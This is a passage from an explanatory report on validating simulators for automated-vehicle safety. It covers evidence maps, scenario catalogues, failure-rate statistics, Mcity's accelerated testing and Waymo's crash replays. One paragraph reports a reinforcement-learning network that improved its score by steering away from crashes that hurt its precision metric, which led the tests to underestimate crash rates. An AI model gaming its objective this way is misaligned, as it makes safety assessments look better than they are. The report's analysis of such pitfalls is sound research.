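distance = average over the 256 squares of (value in real map − value in synthetic map)²

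A small distance means that the system relied on similar parts of both images.

Matching outputs were not a good sign of matching evidence. If they had been, the correlation between agreement in outputs and distance in evidence would have been close to −1. The rank correlations were −0.14 for drivable road, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering, where the distance tended to rise slightly with agreement. Realistic appearance was no better a guide overall. In the synthetic images, the systems tended to rely less on roadside objects such as poles and traffic lights.

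The study also counted cases that scored well on appearance and output but badly on evidence, and found 426 among 2,880 comparisons, or 14.8%. Two unrelated rankings would have produced 13.5%, so the count mainly confirms that evidence scores are only weakly related to appearance and output scores. "Scored well" is also relative to the other images in the experiment. One of the study's lane-line examples had an output agreement of only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect.

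A low correlation could mean that the new measure is just noise, so Safaei and colleagues tested it on networks whose steering cues they knew. They retrained one copy of the steering network to follow a small patch planted in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. They set the patch so that both copies' outputs agreed equally well with the original network's. The measure still distinguished the two copies. The first copy's map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and was about twice as far from the original network's map as the second copy's was.

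This check worked for steering, but a similar one failed for drivable road and lane lines. The team also tried a second method of mapping the evidence. The two methods agreed well about drivable road, with a correlation of 0.87, but hardly at all about steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). For the steering and lane-line systems, an engineer could not safely use the measure to decide which of two simulators is better.

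The measure also does not directly assess safety. It compares single images, without a car braking or turning in response, and a system might switch from one lane edge to the other without any harm. The authors recommend using it only to raise doubts. A large distance is a reason to inspect a simulated result or set it aside, but a small one does not show that the result will hold on the road. Screening the whole set of images takes only about 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

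### How little of the research reaches a verdict

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies in October 2026, of which 179 tried to reduce the reality gap and 56 only measured it. Of the 103 that tried to reduce it without measuring it, 15 did not substantively evaluate whether the remedy worked.

Researchers most often measured the sensor data (107 studies) or the behaviour of the driving system (96). Fewer compared the vehicle's motion (37) or reported safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Nine studies covered at least three of these four groups, and three of those covered all four. Even those three may not show how an error in one group leads to an error in the next, such as when a weak lidar return delays detection and causes a crash. The reviewers did not collect the information needed to check.

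Other researchers often cannot check it either, because 188 of the studies released no code, data or other material. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so companies may have better evidence that they have not published, but a regulator or an outside engineer cannot rely on it.

The reviewers called for shared collections of paired tests that report the full table of passes and failures and separate routine scenarios from those near the limit. Besides checking verdicts, researchers could use these collections to correct simulated scores statistically, as some in robotics have shown.

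### What a test track leaves out

Repeating a simulated test on a track shows how well the simulator matches the track. But the track is also a substitute for real roads, and the simulator omits some of the same things, so their results can match each other and still differ from what would happen on a city street.

The pedestrian dummy at GoMentum had a sensor signature designed to resemble a person's and a soft body that made collisions harmless. But it moved in a straight line at a set speed and did not react to the car, whereas a real person might step back, wave the driver on or start to run. This difference can make a track test too harsh or too lenient. Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, which was wrong for a dummy on a rail but would have been right for some real pedestrians. Others might have stepped into the car's path after it had committed to the turn.

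Traffic was sparse in all of these experiments. The GoMentum tests used one dummy, the VVM tests used one other car, also automated, and the 2021 model cars had no other traffic on their circuit. None tested a situation such as a cyclist blocking the view of a pedestrian while a van follows too closely.

The GoMentum team also used maps from a detailed survey of the site in both the simulator and the real car. The roads were freshly paved and clearly marked, and the speed limit was below 30 miles per hour. A car that depended too heavily on its map could have done well in both environments and then failed where roadworks had changed the road.

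Finally, the equipment limits which scenarios a team can compare. The GoMentum simulations contained a second group of unsafe cases, in which the pedestrian set off late. The team left these out because they were harder to stage with its equipment, so the two-by-two table contains no evidence on whether the simulator simulated them accurately.

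## Scenario catalogues and the step from pass rates to a failure rate

Paired tests can show whether a simulator gives the right pass or fail result for a particular scenario, but somebody still has to choose the scenarios. Waiting for dangerous ones to occur by chance is slow, so developers compile catalogues and test the car on each entry, which gives them a pass rate. A regulator also needs to know how often the car will fail on the road, which depends on how common each scenario is there and on what the catalogue leaves out.

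### From a description to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines three levels of scenario. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car following a truck around a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario describes the situation with quantities, such as lane width, curve radius and the vehicles' positions, and gives each a range. It can also include how often each value occurs and how the values are related. For example, the truck must be ahead of the car, and lane width may vary with curve radius. A concrete scenario gives every quantity a single value, and only concrete scenarios can be run.

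The levels exist because experts discuss hazards in words, while a simulator needs numbers, and some meaning can be lost in the conversion. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 literature review, identifies mismatches between the ODD's description in words and its parameters as a major source of incomplete specifications. For example, if rainfall rate is the only parameter for "rain", no concrete scenario will include the spray behind a truck.

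A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, so engineers have to sample it. They can group values that should produce the same behaviour and test one from each group, test the values at the edges of a range, or choose combinations systematically. They can also draw values at random from recorded traffic, or use a search program that moves towards failures. Random draws let engineers estimate how often the car would fail in that logical scenario, if the recorded frequencies are right. A search finds more failures, but their number is a poor guide to the failure rate unless engineers correct for how they chose the tests, as importance sampling does.

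### Where the scenarios come from

PEGASUS was a German research project on automated motorway driving. Its method, as summarised in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), combines expert knowledge with traffic recordings to produce logical scenarios, which are stored in a database with criteria for judging the car. Engineers then run tests in simulation, on proving grounds and finally in real traffic. The database describes each scenario in six layers: the road, fixed infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions such as weather, and digital information such as maps.

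The project derived its basic list of motorway scenarios from possible collisions. Another vehicle could hit the front, side or rear of the automated car, and could start from several positions around it. Working through these possibilities produces scenarios that may not appear in the recordings. However, the scheme leaves out single-vehicle crashes, such as a skid off the road.

Each source of scenarios has a different weakness. Driving data can show how often situations occur, but contain few rare ones. Crash records cover dangerous situations, but mostly ones that human drivers failed to handle, and an automated car may fail in others. Experts can imagine events nobody has recorded, but cannot reliably say how common they are. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, add that organisations usually collect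 scenarios from one region or country. European projects are linking scenario databases so developers can search them together, but it is still hard to find enough scenarios to cover a whole ODD.

The standard ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) gives guidance on building and using a scenario catalogue for motorways and other limited-access roads. It starts from risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. The analysis considers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not weaknesses of a particular system, such as a neural network that misclassifies certain objects. Different manufacturers can therefore use the same catalogue, but each needs to analyse its own software separately. A catalogue based only on roads and traffic would not identify a weakness such as Apollo's switching between decisions in the California pedestrian tests, though one of its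 scenarios might happen to trigger it.

### What full coverage leaves open

Coverage is the share of a chosen list or range that the tests have included. The main measures of coverage count different things, and a car can still be unsafe even if its tests score 100% on any of them.

| Measure | What a full score means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter grid | The tests included every combination of the selected parameter values | Failures between the selected values or outside their ranges |
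| Combinations of conditions | Every pair, or every group of three, of the listed conditions occurred together in some test | Failures that need a larger combination |
| Situation coverage | Every listed kind of situation occurred at least once | Variations within a situation, and kinds not on the list |
| Share of the ODD | The tests included every category of road, weather and so on in the ODD's definition | Untested combinations, and conditions the definition does not mention |

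A full grid soon becomes unmanageable. Ten parameters with five values each give about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) concrete scenarios. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they may miss a failure that requires low sun, a wet road and a motorcycle together. Even the full grid could miss a failure confined to a narrow range of timings, like some of those in the California tests.

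Coverage also depends on how engineers divide up the conditions. If they count all rain as one category, one test in drizzle covers it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures which conditions were tested, not how often the car will fail. A newer standard, ISO 34505 (2025), has separate clauses on the coverage of completed tests, the validity of the simulation and how often the tested situations occur in reality.

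### Weighting failures by how often situations occur

To turn test results into a failure rate, a developer needs the operational profile. Divide all the encounters in the ODD into classes that do not overlap. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of encounters, and the car fails in a fraction pᵢ of them, its overall chance of failure per encounter is

P = Σ wᵢpᵢ

The following figures are invented for illustration.

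| Class of encounter | Share of encounters (w) | Chance of failure (p) | Contribution (w × p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.98 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.98 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Difficult | 0.019 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rare and dangerous | 0.001 | 10⁻² | 10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 1 | | 12.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The car fails about 1.3 times in every 100,000 encounters. The rarest class makes up one encounter in a thousand but 78% of the failures.

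If the developer runs 1,000 tests from each of the three classes, the car should fail about 10 of the 3,000, for a pass rate of 99.7%. Treating the 0.3% of tests it fails as its failure rate on the road would overstate the risk by a factor of about 260. Adding 7,000 routine tests would raise the pass rate to 99.9% without making the car any safer.

Errors in the rarest class matter most. If the simulator missed half the failures there, the estimate of P would fall from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.8 × 10⁻⁵. If that class's share of encounters doubled, perhaps because the car moved to another city, the true P would rise by 78% with no change to the software.

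The formula counts all failures equally. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a fuller calculation that also multiplies each crash probability by the severity of the consequences, so a death counts for more than a scraped bumper.

Leaving out a class can distort the estimate more than any of these errors. Suppose the catalogue lacks a kind of situation that makes up one encounter in 10,000, and the car fails in half of those encounters. The true P is then higher by 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, about four times the original total. Even with perfect estimates for every listed class, the developer would report only about a fifth of the true risk.

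### Estimating what the catalogue has missed

Developers can estimate how often unlisted situations occur without knowing what they are. For example, they can fix the catalogue and then check it against new driving data. If N independent encounters all match an entry, the chance that the next one does not is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 encounters is unlisted therefore takes about 30,000 encounters that all match an entry.

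Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, can estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not seen before, when new kinds of situation keep appearing. This chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If a fleet records 100,000 encounters and ten kinds appear only once, the estimate is 10 / 100,000, or 10⁻⁴, which equals the share of the missing class in the example above.

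Both methods assume that future driving will resemble the recorded driving and that somebody can recognise a new kind of situation. If "pedestrian crossing" is one broad class, a person carrying a large mirror across the road will not count as new. The methods also don't show how the car will react to an unlisted situation. Without other evidence, a cautious developer would assume that the car fails every time and add the unlisted situations' whole share of encounters to P.

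Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has a more fundamental objection to relying on lists. He argues that rare surprises may form a long tail of a huge number of kinds, each so uncommon that finding and fixing them one at a time barely reduces the risk.

Two imaginary worlds illustrate his point. In both, one encounter in 10,000 is a surprise. In the first, there are ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100,000 encounters. A fleet that records a million encounters will almost certainly meet all ten, and its engineers can fix the car's response to each. In the second, there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million encounters. The same fleet will meet only about 95 of them. Fixing the car's responses to those removes less than a tenth of the problem, and most of the surprises in the next million encounters will be of new kinds.

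Good–Turing estimation can distinguish these worlds. The number of surprises the fleet sees exactly once would probably be zero in the first world and about 90 in the second, which correctly suggests that many more remain in the second. Koopman's objection is therefore stronger against removing the tail by extending the catalogue than against measuring the tail's total size. In the second world, the car has to respond safely to things its developers did not anticipate. Developers could test whether it does by withholding some unusual scenarios from the engineers who build the software.

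Some researchers try to generate rare scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use one language model to invent scenarios for an autonomous system and another to criticise them. A simulator runs the scenarios, and the program uses the results to produce similar scenarios or try new ones. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it doesn't show how often the invented scenarios would occur in real operation, so it cannot supply the weights in the formula.

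The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) deliberately leaves unforeseeable events out of its evaluation, because the United Nations safety principle for automated vehicles covers injuries and deaths in crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The framework still recommends collecting unforeseeable events that are preventable, to improve later systems. This may be a fair basis for deciding what to require of a manufacturer, but it cannot give a complete failure rate because unforeseeable crashes also injure people. The framework checks its traffic scenarios against crash data from Germany, the United States and Japan, which can reveal gaps but relies on crashes that have already happened.

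### When the tests and the road have a different mix

Developers rarely know the operational profile exactly, and it may change after the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what bound on the probability of failure a test record without failures can still support in either case. They were writing about nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. The one at Britain's Sizewell B power station, for example, was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000.

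If a system passes N independent tests in the same proportions as real operation, RAND's calculation applies, and the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/N. When the proportions differ, Bishop and Povyakalo's cautious bound is

P ≤ max(wᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

Here nᵢ is the number of failure-free tests in class i, wᵢ is the class's share of real operation, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The class with the fewest tests relative to its share of operation determines the bound, because the test results are consistent with most of the failures occurring in that class.

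In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests from five classes. The rarest class is expected to make up 0.2% of demands, so it gets only six tests. If that expectation is right, the bound is 0.001. If the class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 0.040, although the system and its test results are the same. Six passes are compatible with a failure probability as high as 39% in that class, and 10.2% of 39% is about 4%. The simple formula gives a more cautious bound of 0.051.

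Extra tests can prevent most of this. Running 300 more in the rarest class, a 10% increase in the total, would have kept the bound at 0.0022. Running 300 more in each of the five classes would have kept it at 0.001, as long as no class's share rose by more than 0.1. A carmaker unsure how many cyclists its cars will meet could run far more cyclist tests than the expected profile requires. Adding tests to the listed classes does not help with a class that nobody has listed, because that class has no tests.

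The assumption that tests are independent is also doubtful for driving scenarios. A thousand slightly different cut-ins may exercise the same part of the software, so they give less evidence than a thousand unrelated encounters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derived cautious bounds that account for an assessor's doubts about independence.

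### Testing by scenario or by mile

Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the common industry claim that testing chosen scenarios improves safety more efficiently than accumulating miles. They use the probability of failure per scenario as their measure, which is the chance that a car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. Driving real or simulated miles amounts to drawing scenarios in this way. Catalogue testing usually divides the operational design domain (ODD) into logical scenarios and runs some tests in each.

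Their simplest model has a car with one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of real encounters. If any test triggers the fault, engineers repair it completely and introduce no new ones. After t random encounters, the chance that the fault remains is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)ᵗ. In catalogue testing, the chance of triggering the fault depends on which logical scenario a test comes from. If tᵢ tests come from logical scenario i, and each has a chance dᵢ of triggering the fault, the expected failure probability is

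q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × …

Suppose there are 100 logical scenarios, and a fault occurs in 1% of encounters with only one of them. The developer can run 10,000 tests, either drawn at random from ordinary driving or divided equally among the scenarios. Equal division gives the scenario with the fault 100 tests, however common it is on the road.

| How common the faulty scenario is | Chance that catalogue tests miss the fault | Chance that random encounters miss it |
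|---|---|---|
| 1 encounter in 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 1 encounter in 10 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |

Catalogue testing is much better at finding a fault in a rare scenario, because random driving would reach that scenario only about once. When the faulty scenario is common, random driving reaches it about 1,000 times, while 99% of the catalogue's tests cover other scenarios. If the fault is spread evenly across every scenario, the catalogue does better only if its tests are more likely than random driving to trigger it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

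The number of faults a method finds is also not a reliable guide to how much it improves safety. An IBM study found that more than 60% of the faults in some large software systems were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these could improve safety less than fixing one fault that appears every five years. For simplicity, the model assumes that repairs are perfect and that every test costs the same. In practice, a simulated scenario costs far less than a long drive on the road, and developers can devote more tests to the weaknesses they suspect.

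### Comparing simulated and real failure rates

All these calculations need failure probabilities for the real car. If the tests are simulated, the developer must also show that the simulator gives similar probabilities. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity, which compares the failure rates estimated from simulated and real tests. A simulator meets the standard if

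Pr(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence.

They illustrate the method with invented results. The real car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%), and the simulated car has 45 in 2,000 (2.25%). The developer has decided in advance to accept the simulator if there is at least 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The observed difference is only 1.15 points, but because the samples are small, the confidence is just 83%. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios raises it to 91%. The developer then improves the simulator, and the simulated car has 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%). The confidence rises just above 95%, so the simulator passes.

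The chosen tolerance of 2 percentage points is generous, since it is more than half the real rate. The rule also treats underestimates and overestimates of risk the same. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Two similar rates can also come from entirely different failures, so this comparison cannot replace checks on individual scenarios.

More simulation can't make up for a shortage of real data either. In the last part of the example, the developer runs 50,000 scenarios in the approved simulator and estimates a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That narrow interval is for the simulated car. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a real near-miss rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5%.

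The method is least useful for crashes, the failures that matter most, because they are so rare that 500 road scenarios would probably contain none. A simulator in which the car could never crash would match that result perfectly. Zhao and colleagues say that developers would need other evidence in this case, including the quality of the simulator's physical models and of the process used to build it. They leave how to combine that evidence with the test results to future work.

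## Testing at Mcity with dangerous encounters made more frequent

Crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as on real roads, so engineers may have to simulate hundreds of millions of short drives to estimate a crash rate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) cut that number to tens of thousands in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They worked at the University of Michigan, home of Mcity, a closed track for testing automated vehicles. In their simulator, other vehicles make dangerous moves far more often than real drivers do, and the team scales down the crash count to correct for this.

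### How the simulator chooses dangerous moves

The method starts with a model of natural traffic, which the team built from two large collections of recorded driving in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each vehicle probabilities of changing lane and of braking or accelerating by different amounts. Drawing moves at random from these probabilities produces ordinary traffic, with an occasional dangerous move. The team could not use the standard driving models in SUMO, the open-source traffic simulator it worked with, because SUMO's developers designed them so that vehicles never collide.

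A second program detects moments when another vehicle could endanger the car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. For each move a vehicle could make, the program multiplies the probability that a real driver would make it by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. It adds up the results for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total. At most moments every total is zero, and traffic continues as normal.

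In the 2023 version, a neural network then sets the probability, from 0.1% to 99.9%, that the chosen vehicle makes its dangerous move. All the other vehicles keep driving naturally. The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a score for the outcome. In a preliminary experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because vehicles could affect the outcome in so few time steps. The network began to learn after the team discarded the other 99.3% of time steps. The "dense" in the title refers to the data that remained.

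The network's score depends on how few tests are needed to estimate the crash rate precisely, not on how many crashes the network causes. When the team let the network collect its own training data, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. The network could improve its score by avoiding crashes that made the estimate less precise, and those crashes then disappeared from its training data. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting all the training data with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous move.

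### Correcting the crash count

The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Let x stand for everything the other vehicles do in one encounter. Its probability is p(x) in natural traffic and q(x) in the more dangerous traffic, and 1(crash) equals 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. Then

estimated crash probability = mean of 1(crash) × p(x)/q(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the encounter's weight. If the simulator made a move 1,000 times as likely and a crash followed, that crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. An encounter lasts for many time steps, so the program calculates a ratio at each step and multiplies the ratios together.

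Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously in one encounter in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 1% of those cases. Its crash probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per encounter. The simulator makes another vehicle cut in during one encounter in ten, so each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻¹ = 0.001. In 100,000 encounters, about 10,000 involve cut-ins and 100 end in crashes. The weighted total is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and dividing by 100,000 gives 10⁻⁶, the crash probability with real drivers.

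The test needs fewer encounters because more of them end in crashes. An estimate based on k equally weighted crashes has a relative error of about 1/√k, so an error of 10% takes about 100 crashes. At one crash per 10⁶ encounters, ordinary testing would need 100 / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸ encounters. If crashes are 1,000 times as frequent, 100 / 10⁻³ = 10⁵ encounters are enough.

This is the ideal case, in which every crash has the same weight. In practice the weights vary, and a few heavily weighted crashes can dominate the estimate. In the basic experiment by Feng and colleagues, the dangerous traffic raised the crash rate per drive by a factor of about 20,000, from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³, but reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100.

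The method also requires that any encounter that could cause a crash in natural traffic remains possible in the dangerous traffic. Even then, it may be slow to reveal unusual weaknesses, because the program estimates the danger of each move by assuming the car under test responds roughly as a human driver would. If the car sometimes swerves when a motorcycle passes normally, the program won't make such passes more frequent. A short test may then include no crashes of this kind. In that case the error margin, which is calculated from the crashes that did occur, will be too narrow.

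### How much testing the method saves

Feng and colleagues counted the tests needed to get a 90% confidence interval extending no more than 30% either side of the estimate.

| Test | Ordinary tests needed | Accelerated tests needed | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m drives | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km drives | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
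| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car at Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the first row, the team ran 234 million ordinary drives and 3.15 million accelerated ones, using a computer model of an automated car. After weighting, the crash rates, types of crash, impact speeds and near-miss statistics matched within the precision of the experiment, which is good evidence that the weighting works.

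Both sets of drives used the same traffic model, however, so their agreement does not show that either matched real roads. The team calls its estimates unbiased, but defines this as having the same expected value as ordinary tests in the simulator. It also asserts that results in the simulated traffic can represent real-world safety, because the traffic model comes entirely from real driving data. Substituting these tests for real driving depends on that claim, which needs separate evidence.

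The savings of roughly 1,000 to 2,400 times in simulation are a better guide than the much larger savings on the tracks. The track comparison is a calculation, since nobody drove the 25 million laps. The team had also replaced its traffic model with a simpler one for the track tests, because even 10,000 or so laps would have been too many for a university group.

### A real car among virtual vehicles

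The track tests used augmented reality, a form of vehicle-in-the-loop testing. A real Lincoln MKZ drove on an otherwise empty track while a simulator ran a virtual copy of the track, full of traffic. The car sent its position to the simulator, which moved the virtual vehicles in response and sent their positions back by radio. If a virtual vehicle cut in, the real car braked. Collisions with virtual vehicles caused no damage, so the team could test encounters too dangerous to stage with real ones.

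The car's steering, brakes and onboard computer were real, which avoids some errors that simulating them could introduce. The radio link added an average delay of 33 milliseconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels about a metre. Feng and colleagues considered this delay acceptable.

The tests did not cover the car's ability to detect other vehicles. The team had software that could draw virtual vehicles into the camera images, but Autoware, the open-source program driving the car, received their positions directly by radio. It would therefore have avoided a white lorry against a bright sky even if the cameras could not have detected one. The car also located itself using high-precision satellite navigation and a detailed map. The crash rate therefore measures how well the car plans and carries out its movements when it has nearly perfect information.

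### What happens if the traffic model is wrong

Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously in five of every 10,000 encounters, but the rate in the traffic model is one in 10,000. The car still crashes in 1% of these cases, so its true crash probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. Each crash should have a weight of 0.005, but the program uses 0.001, so the estimate is five times too low. Running more tests reduces the random variation in the estimate but doesn't correct this error, which comes from the traffic model.

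| Accelerated encounters | Crashes | Estimate | 95% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.98 to 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Ordinary tests with the same traffic model would give the same wrong answer, so acceleration does not cause this error and may make it easier to correct. If the team has recorded every move and its probability, it can recalculate the weights when better traffic data arrive, without rerunning the tests. It can also try several plausible cut-in rates and report how much the estimate changes. Recalculation cannot help with moves that the model leaves out, because they never happen in the tests.

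An error of this kind is plausible because dangerous moves are rare in the recordings researchers use to build traffic models. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared two models of the variation in how people drive. One used the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme behaviour is extraordinarily rare. The other used a shifted power law, in which the probability falls much more slowly as behaviour becomes more extreme. The normal distribution produced significantly fewer crashes than occur in reality, while the power law's crash rates did not differ significantly from real ones. Two models can therefore describe everyday driving similarly but predict different crash rates.

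### How researchers checked the simulated traffic

The Michigan group's most detailed check was at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that had the fourth-highest crash rate of any in the state. In *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on vehicle movements recorded there by roadside sensors. In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality.

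That agreement is less impressive because the team had adjusted the model to produce it. On its own, the network could cause far too many crashes, so the team added a program that checked for moments when the network was about to make two vehicles collide. The program let the crash happen with a set probability and otherwise altered the vehicles' movements to prevent it. The team adjusted this probability until the overall crash rate matched police records, then adjusted it separately for each type of crash.

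Other comparisons are more informative because the team did not use them in this adjustment. The simulated crashes were close in severity to those in police reports. The model also reproduced the recorded speeds, the gaps at which drivers gave way, how often vehicles came within 10 metres of each other, and how soon one vehicle entered a space that another had just left.

Near misses are especially useful because a model can produce the right crash rate for the wrong reasons. In the example above, suppose human drivers crash in one of every 500 dangerous cut-ins. With five cut-ins per 10,000 encounters, they crash once in a million encounters. A model with only one cut-in per 10,000 encounters would give the same crash rate if its simulated drivers crashed in one of every 100 cut-ins. It would still underestimate the automated car's crash rate fivefold, because the car would meet too few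 cut-ins in the simulation. Counting near misses could expose the error, since real traffic would contain about five times as many as the model.

The validation covers a narrow range of conditions. The team compared crashes at only one roundabout and used a second, in Germany, to check only normal driving. They also simulated a small road network, but the traffic they compared it with came from SUMO, a traffic simulator. Yan and colleagues note that people may drive differently around automated vehicles, which none of these comparisons tested. Feng and colleagues used a different model in their accelerated tests, though Yan and colleagues suggest that their own could replace it.

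### The 2026 assessment of Autoware

Mcity has since developed the method into a proposed independent safety test. *TeraSim* (2025) describes Mcity's open-source simulator and acknowledges that crash-rate estimates are accurate only if the simulated traffic is representative of real driving.

The newer traffic model produces crashes by imitating human error. At each time step, every vehicle has a small chance of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. Liu and colleagues adjust the frequency of different kinds of error, run the simulation, compare the mix of crashes with real statistics and repeat. They assume that doubling an error's frequency doubles the crashes it causes, but this is only roughly true, so they keep each new frequency between half and twice the previous one.

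After this process, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). As at the roundabout, the close match mainly shows that the calibration worked. The team could not compare the simulated traffic's density, speeds or waiting times at lights with real data, because Mcity is a closed track with no everyday traffic to record.

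The team then ran about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity with Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the driving program, again giving it the exact positions of other vehicles. It crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The same figure appeared in an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), so it may not describe the current software.

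The traffic model does not have to be very accurate to show that this software was much less safe than a human driver. If the simulated traffic were five times too dangerous, Autoware would still crash about 200 times as often as people do. But with an error that large, the method could not show that a car is 20% safer than a human driver. Autoware also crashed so often that acceleration was hardly necessary. About 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would have produced some 30 crashes, enough for the precision that Feng and colleagues required. Acceleration saves the most testing for very safe cars, but their results are also the most sensitive to errors in the traffic model.

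The laps also exposed faults in the software. In one small roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid an entering vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed scenario could easily have missed it. The team reported the fault and Autoware's developers corrected it. In another case, the car stopped in a junction because Autoware predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would keep going.

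Liu and colleagues repeated the laps on the real track with a Lincoln MKZ and virtual traffic. They saw various crashes, including one in which a virtual vehicle ran a red light and the MKZ braked too late. They described the crashes as consistent with the simulation but did not publish a crash rate for the track, so readers cannot tell how closely the track results matched the simulation.

A separate test did include a car's own sensors. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 encountered five versions of a dummy vehicle turning across its path and five of a child dummy stepping into the road. It passed all ten tests, but ten staged encounters are far too few to estimate a crash rate.

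A more demanding check of the whole method would be to use it to estimate the crash rate of a car that has already driven millions of miles on public roads, then compare the estimate with the car's actual crash record. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this.

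## Waymo's simulated crashes and its record on the road

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the obvious choice for comparing simulated results with a long record on the road. It published simulated safety results in 2021 and 2022, before it had a large driverless record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and had crashed much less often than human drivers. The simulations had also suggested that the cars would crash less often, but they did not predict a crash rate. The cars have also made dangerous mistakes that do not appear in crash figures.

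### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software had been driving in the fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Waymo ran its first driverless taxis in Chandler, and all the authors worked for the company.

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes in those years. The team obtained records for 92, and one road had changed too much to simulate. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the other 91 from police reports, photographs and similar evidence, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why. The team then left out road users that Waymo's car could not replace, such as motorcyclists and pedestrians, and drivers on roads that Waymo's maps or its operational design domain (ODD) did not cover. That left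 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, one at a time. Of the drivers, 52 were initiators, who made the first surprising move, such as running a red light. The other 39 were responders, who had to react to someone else's move.

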